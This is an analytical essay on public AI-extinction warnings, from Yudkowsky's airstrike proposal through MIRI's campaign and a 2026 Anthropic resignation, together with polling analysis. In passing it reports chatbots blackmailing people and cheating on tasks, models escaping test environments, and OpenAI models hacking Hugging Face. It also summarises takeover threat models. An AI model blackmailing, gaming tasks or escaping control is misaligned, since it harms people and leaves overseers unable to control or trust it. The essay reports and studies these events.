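Yudkowsky criticised the six-month pause as too weak in a *TIME* article on 29 March 2023, the day the pause made the news. He wrote that he respected the people who had signed the letter and agreed that a short moratorium would be better than none. He said he would have supported it if anyone had a plan for survival that needed only six months, but he knew of none.

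### The case for a worldwide ban

Yudkowsky's argument is about AI that is smarter than people, rather than AI that only matches them. He argues that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous threshold lies, so a laboratory might cross it without noticing. Today's systems are enormous arrays of numbers that their makers can't interpret, and nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. An AI that didn't care would have other uses for the atoms people are made of, as he had warned in 2008. People would lose any fight against it, as the eleventh century would lose to the twenty-first. They couldn't confine it to computers either, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and start building things in the physical world.

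He also thought nobody would get a second try, because the first failure would kill everyone, including the engineers who would normally learn from it. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach what it could do in 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out alignment, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. Many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. He concluded that the rest of humanity had to step in and stop everyone at once.

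His proposed ban had no end date and no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large clusters of chips that companies use to train AI. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lower that limit as training methods improved, and track every chip sold. International agreements would stop the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

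In context, Yudkowsky was proposing what states should do after a ban is in place, and he asked nothing of private citizens. But his proposal goes further than enforcing a treaty, because treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and this strike would hit a country that hadn't signed. He conceded two days later that this was extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

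The case for such a strike depends on how dangerous the data centre is. Suppose a strike had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. The expected death toll would be 5% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, and assuming the strike removed the danger, it would save lives on average if the data centre had more than a 5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky puts that chance far higher. Someone who thinks all AI development together carries a 10% risk would attribute only a small part of that risk to any one data centre, and would find the proposal appalling.

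### How people took it

People who already worried about extinction argued about the article online for days. One, who put the risk below 20%, called the plan insane. Others replied that anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons should expect to treat it at least as strictly, and that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what this would involve. Among those more concerned with reputation, one feared that the field would lose credibility with people who took alignment seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another thought only Yudkowsky's reputation would suffer, because enough well-known people were now speaking about the risk for audiences to tell them apart.

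One participant sent the article to four friends who didn't work on AI to see how they would react. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought experts' fears justified slowing down drastically. The second found the article overwrought but also wanted safeguards. Four friends can't represent *TIME*'s readers, but their reactions suggest that a person can dislike the article and still accept some of its message.

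At the White House briefing the next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted the prediction that everyone would die but left out the airstrikes. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. The White House transcript shows that the room gave the subject little weight. When the laughter ended, another journalist returned to Evan Gershkovich, an American reporter whom Russia had just detained, and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic". Two days later, *The Independent* reported the exchange under the headline *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023).

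Yudkowsky spent those two days explaining what he had written about airstrikes. On 30 March he answered people who said he had called for violence. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had followed George Orwell's advice to be honest about a policy's harms instead of hiding them behind vague words. But he distinguished the lawful force of states from unlawful attacks by individuals, and warned that blurring the two "may even encourage actual terrorism".

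On 31 March he denied proposing nuclear strikes. He meant that a country might retaliate with nuclear weapons if the allies bombed its data centre with conventional ones. He thought the allies should announce their intentions clearly in advance, because misunderstandings about such intentions had started both world wars. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

The clarifications were careful, but they came after the article had reached a very large audience. The misreading about nuclear weapons was easy to foresee, since Yudkowsky had used the phrase "nuclear exchange" one paragraph after the airstrike. A sceptical reader of the draft might well have caught it. In the article and the clarifications, Yudkowsky doesn't mention showing a draft to anyone else who worked on AI risk. The only permission he mentions is from his partner, to quote an email about their fears for her daughter.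 *TIME*'s editors presumably read the draft, and colleagues may have too.

### MIRI turns to the public

The response to the article helped persuade MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, to change its work. In a strategy update in January 2024, MIRI reported that the article had been *TIME*'s most visited page for a week and that the public had been more receptive than its staff expected. MIRI also changed its work because its staff had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and because Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading laboratories had spoken publicly about extinction. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had also attended one of Chuck Schumer's Senate forums, where Schumer began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", or estimate of the probability of disaster.

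MIRI still gained access to the Senate despite the laughter at the White House. But traffic figures don't measure how many readers the article convinced, and Bourgon was describing only the politicians who had agreed to listen. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes "broad public communication and policy change" as the institute's new top priority.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed with the choice in a note to the January update. She thought the institute would achieve more with technical research aimed at government advisers and laboratory managers than with philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter warned that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard and researchers then appeared to make progress, even illusory progress, it might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings.

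That May, MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy, which aims to persuade the major powers to "shut down" the most advanced AI development. MIRI wrote that its staff wanted to shatter the Overton window rather than shift it. Several people had advised the communications manager to be more diplomatic and to build up credibility rather than lose it by sounding strange. MIRI considered this advice and rejected it, reasoning that other organisations already took the cautious approach, that audiences recognise political manoeuvring, and that nobody would take measures this drastic without hearing the full reason for them. It accepted that people might stop inviting its staff to things for a while.

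One of MIRI's writers says in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". But it is hard to give up respectability without risking credibility, because most listeners judge a warning by who gives it.

The strategy also included a search for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited. The search yielded little beyond Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who co-wrote Yudkowsky's next book.

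### A bestseller and its critics

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made much the same case that Yudkowsky had made in *TIME*. MIRI released a draft treaty alongside the book.

In its first week the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic non-fiction combined, and eighth for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These rankings only compare the book's sales with those of its competitors that week. MIRI's account of the launch doesn't include the number of copies sold, but reports millions of views for the authors' interviews. MIRI also admits that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

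The book's endorsers were unusually varied, including the economist Ben Bernanke, Bengio, a retired three-star general, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But as with the pause letter, a name on the list doesn't prove agreement. Some of the praise could have come from someone who put the risk of extinction at 2%. Suzanne Spaulding, a former Department of Homeland Security official, praised the book for raising a serious issue that "demands" attention, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a sober book on "the very real risks of AI".

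Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stephen Marche attacked it in *The New York Times*, while *The Guardian* praised it. It was also criticised in *Asterisk*, a magazine closer to the AI safety community, with roots in effective altruism. Clara Collier's review there was unfavourable, though she granted that the book was up to date and accessible.

The most detailed attack was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. It first objects to the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and nobody could have predicted that this would make us fond of ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce equally surprising desires. The founders reply that evolution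 can change only the genome, which contains none of what a brain learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every number in the network directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child, and children usually absorb the values they grow up with.

They also reject the claim that people will get only one try. For a long period, AI systems will probably be able to resist control sometimes but not defeat everyone, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. Engineers could find and fix problems during that time, as they did with aeroplanes. They mainly object that the book offers almost no experimental evidence and that its theory could fit any behaviour. Under that theory, a friendly chatbot may be pretending, and a hostile one confirms the danger.

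A commenter answered that some dangers would appear only in systems much more capable than today's, so their absence now proves little. That is a fair reply, but it also limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can claim. Their book cites chatbots blackmailing people or cheating on tasks as support for their theory, and if friendly behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence, these cases should be treated with some caution too. The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 don't settle the matter, because they show both that AI can evade its makers' control, as Yudkowsky and Soares feared, and that companies can catch it doing so before it is strong enough to kill anyone.

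Barnett and his co-authors acknowledge that no single text unites people who work on AI safety, but they chose this book because they regard Yudkowsky as that community's "central figure". Other researchers worry about AI for quite different reasons, but readers who judge the field by its most visible member may discount those reasons too if they find the evolution comparison unconvincing.

### Money and meetings

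MIRI's account of what the book achieved is cautious, though MIRI has an interest in the book's success. MIRI says several members of Congress told its staff that the book had affected their thinking, but it doesn't name them or identify anything they did as a result. Bourgon gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, and a MIRI researcher spoke to scientific advisers at the United Nations. These invitations count against the prediction that MIRI would lose its access to officials by using blunt language, though other officials may have quietly decided to avoid it.

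The money is easier to measure. In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and another fund added $1.6 million. The 195 new donors gave a little under $700,000, or 38% of the $1.8 million. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

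The new donors are the most likely mobilisation gain, although MIRI doesn't report how many of them had read the book. Moskovitz's gift is harder to classify because he had already paid for a great deal of work on AI risk through Open Philanthropy. Some of his $10 million might otherwise have gone to another organisation in the field, in which case MIRI gained much more than the field did.

### Eighty-nine people at Harvard

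On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard University. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before the event and again at the end. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and put counterarguments to him. Soares also took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched.

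People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

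Newcomers moved the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

So 60% of the newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the experts lowered theirs and none raised them. That 20% is only two experts, which is weak evidence that the argument works only on people who don't know enough to resist it. If experts who change their minds are equally likely to go either way, both would lower their estimates one time in four. The newcomers' result is firmer, since nine people raising their estimates and none lowering them is very unlikely to be chance. Even so, if 15% of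 such newcomers would normally lower their estimates, a group of fifteen would include none of them about 9% of the time.

The audience was also unlike the public. These people had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, about 70% of American voters and 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. AI researchers who were asked a similar question about the probability of extinction in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of this audience's estimate before the event. Because the survey covered only people who attended, it could not detect whether the book's title had driven sceptics away.

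The study had no comparison group that heard a critic speak for the same hour, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given a higher number because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted one. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits. The survey does show that some interested newcomers became more worried after hearing the argument and objections to it in person. It included no question about whether their trust in Soares or the field had changed, so it can't measure a loss of credibility.

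### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to court documents, had written about "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). *Fortune* called him an "AI doomer" in the headline. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Someone also fired shots at the house within three days, but the authorities linked only the petrol bomb to hatred of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*).

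Attention soon turned to two campaign groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. Both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI said in a statement that he had joined its public forum on the chat service Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026). None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and given him a warning.

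After the attack, a moderator banned his account and began deleting his messages, as was usual, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) also reports PauseAI's argument that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to take part. That is plausible in general, but this man had access to a peaceful group for two years, and his case can't show how many others such groups have calmed down.

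It is just as hard to blame any particular warning, because by 2026 a person could have picked up the fear of extinction from Nobel laureates, company executives or Altman himself, who signed the one-sentence statement in 2023. A reader could still accept Yudkowsky's prediction and ignore his insistence in 2023 that only states should use force, and someone who expects everyone to die soon may not want to wait for a treaty. Alexander Berger's worry about the one reader in a thousand who draws the wrong lesson applies here too. The suspect's state of mind may also have mattered. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing on 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

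Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He connected the attack to a time of "great anxiety" about AI, called the fear justified (Semafor, *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI*, 2026), and did not use the attack to dismiss the people who warn about AI.

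## How did one resignation in September 2026 come to define the debate?

Five months after the attack on Altman's home, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He was not famous or senior, and he did not work on alignment.

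### What Coxon claimed

Coxon posted the thread on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can automatically improve its own abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but he blamed them for different things. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He believed Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

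He also objected to private companies making such decisions. He told Ramkumar, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, that it was "kind of insane" for this to happen on engineers' laptops in San Francisco instead of in "a bunker in the desert", as with the Manhattan Project. In his sixth post he suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, but Forlini was right that the thread gave ordinary readers nothing to do.

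Coxon's accusations were narrower than many readers probably assumed. Stanciuc points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

His most striking claim was that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who tried to sound sensible in the press admitted in private that they were afraid. Unlike a prediction that AI will kill everyone, this claim can be checked now, because Anthropic's employees can say whether they think AI might do so.

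### Colleagues who agreed

Several of them did so within hours. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that this was "a time that calls for extreme caution".

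Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and it was not unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of AI. Someone who knew that survey would have learned little from the number, but it was news that the person in charge of alignment research at Anthropic would say it publicly.

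People soon mixed up the warnings. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, whereas Hubinger's ten-year period runs until 2036. Hubinger meant the death of every human, while Marks included "similarly bad outcomes". The following evening, the presenter of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) attributed the 10% to Coxon.

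The computer scientist Cal Newport confused the employees with their employer. The title of his article, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents their warnings as a threat by the company. The article calls Hubinger and Marks "representatives" of Anthropic, although Marks had written that he was not speaking for it. Some readers evidently saw the people giving the warnings and the company they were warning about as one group.

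### The companies and the politicians

Anthropic first told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment. Amodei was less guarded that weekend, publishing an essay on slowing AI development on Saturday and telling CNN on Sunday, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that the industry had lied about the risks "for too long".

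Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo argues that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". It may have cost something, because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had accused his own industry of lying just as the company was about to sell shares to the public.

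It is hard to credit Coxon with Amodei's position, because Anthropic had already proposed in June that the whole industry slow down, according to the Center for AI Safety. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also said, days before Coxon's thread, that AI was speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Coxon probably did more to draw attention to these executives' views than to change them.

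Politicians reacted quickly too. Lichtenberg reports that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. In the United States, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, both expressed concern. None of the earlier resignations or mass statements had produced such a fast response from both parties.

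Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned. Ramkumar told PBS News Hour that people on the left and right now wanted regulation but agreed on little about what it should contain. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has long accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger for its own benefit. Within a week of the thread, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

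### Why did this warning spread?

By the morning of 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times Leike's 6.1 million. Sharma's resignation in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in two days. Each display of a post counts as a view, so fewer than 169 million people saw Coxon's.

The wording of Coxon's resignation may explain a little of why it came to define the debate. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which an outsider could take for a dispute about an employer's priorities. Sharma warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", and Gizmodo complained that he did not name the perils. Coxon wrote plainly that everybody might die soon.

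Ramkumar gave more weight to Coxon's decision to leave the industry, since he no longer stood to gain from it. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. People could more easily suspect Hubinger of marketing, because he still worked for a company that hoped to be worth up to $2 trillion. But telling investors that nobody at the company knows how to control its future product seems unlikely to help sell shares.

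Lichtenberg attributes the gap to the backlash against data centres, which had grown quickly. Americans were evenly split three ways in February 2026, but by March a majority were opposed. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People angry about their electricity bills may be more receptive to the claim that AI companies are reckless, even if they don't believe the warnings about extinction.

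Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has a similar explanation. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September the ground had dried, partly because OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and AI was making breakthroughs in mathematics.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. When AI company employees published their letter in July, data centres were already unpopular and models had already escaped from test environments. The letter carried many more names than Coxon's thread, including Anthropic co-founders, but had far less effect.

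### Cascades

The thread may also have spread partly because many people were already sharing it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it and make it seem more plausible to others, whether or not it is true. Lichtenberg adds that small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can determine which of several similar warnings spreads widely.

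The related idea of an information cascade shows how little a large crowd's agreement can mean. Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is credible, and each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. The first two follow their own clues. If they agree, the third person should copy them even if her own clue disagrees, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied the first two whatever her own clue was, so she learns nothing from the third's choice and copies them too. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts over with the next two people.

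The first two people are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so when a crowd forms, it is wrong about 31% of the time (16 divided by 52), however many people join it. If 101 people had each judged by their own clue alone, the majority would have been wrong about 2% of the time. The 790,000 people who liked Coxon's post therefore did not provide 790,000 independent opinions, and the post's reach is almost no evidence of whether AI will kill everyone.

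Hubinger and Marks had their own knowledge of the technology, so they were not copying a crowd in this way. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls their response a preference cascade, in which people reveal beliefs they already held once others make it safer to do so. This description fits the evidence well, since the 2022 survey and the July letter both show that many researchers were worried before Coxon posted.

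But colleagues' opinions aren't fully independent either. Lambert thinks that people at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, ten worried employees at one company are much weaker evidence of danger than ten worried researchers who have never met. Their agreement is still strong evidence for what Coxon said about the mood inside the company.

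### How uncoordinated was it?

Coxon planned his announcement in advance. He had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview, and the story appeared 18 minutes before his thread. Three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. By chance or design, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day.

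Lambert suspects that Coxon told AI safety advocacy groups about his plan beforehand, perhaps that morning, and asked them to help spread the news. He offers no proof, and regards this as normal practice rather than a conspiracy. He also believes that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how many people would see the thread. This is plausible because the two most similar resignations had drawn between one and six million views.

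Even if Lambert is right about the advance notice, the resignation still fits the definition of uncoordinated advocacy. A group that hears about a thread in the morning and shares it that night has helped to publicise it, but has not necessarily agreed to what it says. Neither Lambert nor paddo reports that anyone else had a say in the text. The most quoted number of the week was in Hubinger's reply, so even a colleague who had approved all of Coxon's draft would not have seen that number in it.

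Sceptics attacked the preparation. They treated the 18 minutes as a sign of an organised campaign, although journalists and their sources often agree on a publication time. Some also claimed to have traced funding to fellowships in safety advocacy. paddo considers that evidence thin, but notes that nobody had answered it.

### What critics thought it cost

Lambert thinks Coxon acted in good faith but that the episode was "very bad for the AI ecosystem". He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He thinks the public has now heard the most extreme version of the case for caution, so people who want AI to advance as fast as possible can answer that version and dismiss every other safety concern as part of the same delusion. That would leave little room for anyone who, like him, worries about AI but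 not about extinction.

The mechanism is plausible, and a shared reputation makes this kind of harm possible. But Lambert was writing soon after the thread, about pressure on his own position, and he had no measure of how many people had moved to either extreme. Newport's article is a counterexample. Newport doesn't believe that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, and he called the employees' rhetoric "deranged". Yet he did not conclude that AI was safe. He supported Gary Marcus's recent call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and suggested that Congress should act next.

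Newport also accuses Hubinger of describing the danger too broadly. He thinks the systems to worry about are agents that companies give hacking tools and few restrictions, then leave running unsupervised for days. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue. That would be a useful precaution, but it doesn't answer Hubinger, who was writing about future superintelligence rather than the agents of 2026.

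Lambert disputes the forecast itself. He expects AI to speed up research without making its own abilities grow explosively. People still have to build the models and decide how to use a company's resources, he argues, and AI remains much weaker at some kinds of reasoning than others. One of his readers replied that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a serious loss of control, and that it hadn't required self-improvement. Both can be right, since a system can escape its makers' control without being able to kill everyone.

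Other critics attacked Coxon personally. Lambert describes attempts to discredit Coxon using details of his X account and other personal matters. Some critics said he had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks. Two days after the resignation, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), announcing in the headline that the story "Just Got a Lot More Complicated".

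Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, which is a fair reason to doubt how well he knew the company. But Hubinger and Marks had confirmed the most important part of his account, and his short stay is no reason to doubt them. Established researchers who knew him also vouched for his intentions. In this case a shared reputation protected Coxon, because his critics could not dismiss the warning by discrediting him. If his colleagues had stayed silent, the argument might well have been about how briefly he had worked there.

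### From September to November

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gives a rough idea of what followed. On 29 September it reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and on 13 October that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. On 10 November it reported that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation.

Coxon wanted the dialogue to go much further. According to Ramkumar, he hoped that America, China and other leading economies would agree to slow down together if AI became too powerful. Governments seldom arrange talks in three weeks, so officials had probably begun planning the dialogue before he resigned. The accord also had earlier origins, since the White House already had a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models in August. By late October the newsletter was also reporting fears of a "Hackpocalypse", so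 voters had a reason to want regulation even if they did not believe Coxon.

The change in how people talked about Anthropic is easier to connect to Coxon. Before September, most public criticism of this kind was aimed at OpenAI, and Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely escaped it because of its reputation for caution. Coxon used that reputation against the company, arguing that its good intentions were not much comfort if even the laboratory that understood the danger best was racing. After Hubinger and Amodei largely agreed with him, critics no longer had to prove that Anthropic's leaders feared their own product and could instead ask why the company was still building it.

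Anthropic's plan to sell shares made that question more pressing. The filing it published in October included the end of humanity among the risks it described to investors, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning might have been there without Coxon. Coxon had accused both companies, but the November statement led by the Center for AI Safety was aimed at the one with the better reputation for safety.

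## How much of the public's concern can be traced to any one episode?

The 169 million views of Coxon's first post don't measure how many people it worried. Some viewers already agreed with him, and others scrolled past. Some might have become just as worried without the post, after reading about something else a week later. Opinion polls are a better measure of what people think about AI and extinction, though they rarely show why.

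### What a pollster would need

To measure a warning's effect, a pollster should ask the same question before and after it, because a change of wording can shift the answers more than most warnings could. She also needs a comparison group of similar people who did not hear the warning. If their concern rises too, something else caused at least part of the change. Without such a group, she has to assume that nothing else happened between the two polls that could have frightened people, which is usually false for AI.

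A comparison group is hard to find because people who know about AI tend to be more worried to begin with. In one YouGov survey, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* shows a similar pattern for late 2024, when 36% of all adults were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. So if people who had heard of Coxon were more worried than people who hadn't, that gap might have already existed.

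A pollster can avoid this problem by interviewing the same people twice. Suppose that among people who later hear a warning, 50% are worried beforehand and 58% afterwards, while among people who never hear it, the share rises from 35% to 40%. Someone who polled only afterwards would compare 58% with 40% and attribute the 18-point difference to the warning. But concern among the people who heard it rose by only 8 points, and 5 of those would probably have come without the warning, which leaves 3. This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because people who follow AI news hear about the hacking incidents as well as the resignations.

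The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has data that could serve as the start of such a study. It surveyed about 1,300 Americans on AI in February and March 2026, and surveyed nearly all of them again in June and July. One question was whether AI's effect on the country over the next ten years would be good or bad, which does not specifically measure concern about extinction. But both rounds came before Coxon's thread, so another round with the same people could show whose opinions changed.

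### A series that began too late

The longest record of American concern about extinction itself comes from YouGov, which has asked since 2023 how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Main warnings since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | (Pause letter and Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, five days earlier) |
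| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Hinton leaves Google; one-sentence statement on extinction |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI |
| March 2025 | 37% | None |
| June 2025 | 43% | None |
| 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | Yudkowsky and Soares's book; hunger strikes; Sharma's resignation; employees' petition |

YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, five days after newspapers reported on the pause letter. The series therefore has no measurement from before the letter. The 46% could include people the letter had just alarmed, people who had tried ChatGPT, and people who had worried for years.

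In January 2023, two months before the letter, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans were worried that AI could pose an existential threat. The letter can't have created a worry that most people in that poll already had. The poll taken after the letter worded its question differently, so its nine-point lower result doesn't show that concern fell.

When YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned. A fall of three points could easily be chance, and it is worth working out how easily. The standard error of a percentage, its typical distance from the true figure, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of people:

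April: √(0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810) = 0.35 points

November: √(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,989) = 1.11 points

Difference: √(0.35² + 1.11²) = 1.16 points

The 95% margin is about twice the last figure, so the true fall would be between 0.7 and 5.3 points. This suggests a small but real fall, though the formula assumes a perfectly random sample. Pollsters weight some answers more heavily than others to make a sample match the population, which adds error. In the Annenberg survey, this raised the variance by 67%. A similar increase here would widen the range to between 0.1 and 5.9 points. YouGov also rounds its percentages, and each total adds two rounded numbers, so the gap between the two samples may have been as small as one point. Concern may therefore have fallen slightly in 2023 or not changed at all.

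Between those two polls, the share of Americans who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, a change too large to dismiss. During those months, Hinton and the heads of the largest laboratories were warning of extinction. Some people may have been reacting against the warnings, and others may have got used to ChatGPT.

The 36% for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' report of a survey of 1,110 adults, whose wording matches YouGov's. It is plausible because YouGov (2025) reports 37% for the following March. By the end of June the figure was 43% again. If both 2025 polls had a margin of error of about four points, the margin on the change between them is 5.7 points, so the six-point rise is probably real, though it barely exceeds that margin.

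No major warning explains that rise. Over the same three months, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47%, so concern about extinction seems to have risen along with a more general dislike of AI. Concern had earlier fallen seven points between the polls on either side of Leike's resignation, but hardly anyone would believe that the resignation made Americans less worried. If concern can move six or seven points for reasons unconnected with a famous warning, a similar rise after one is weak evidence that the warning caused it.

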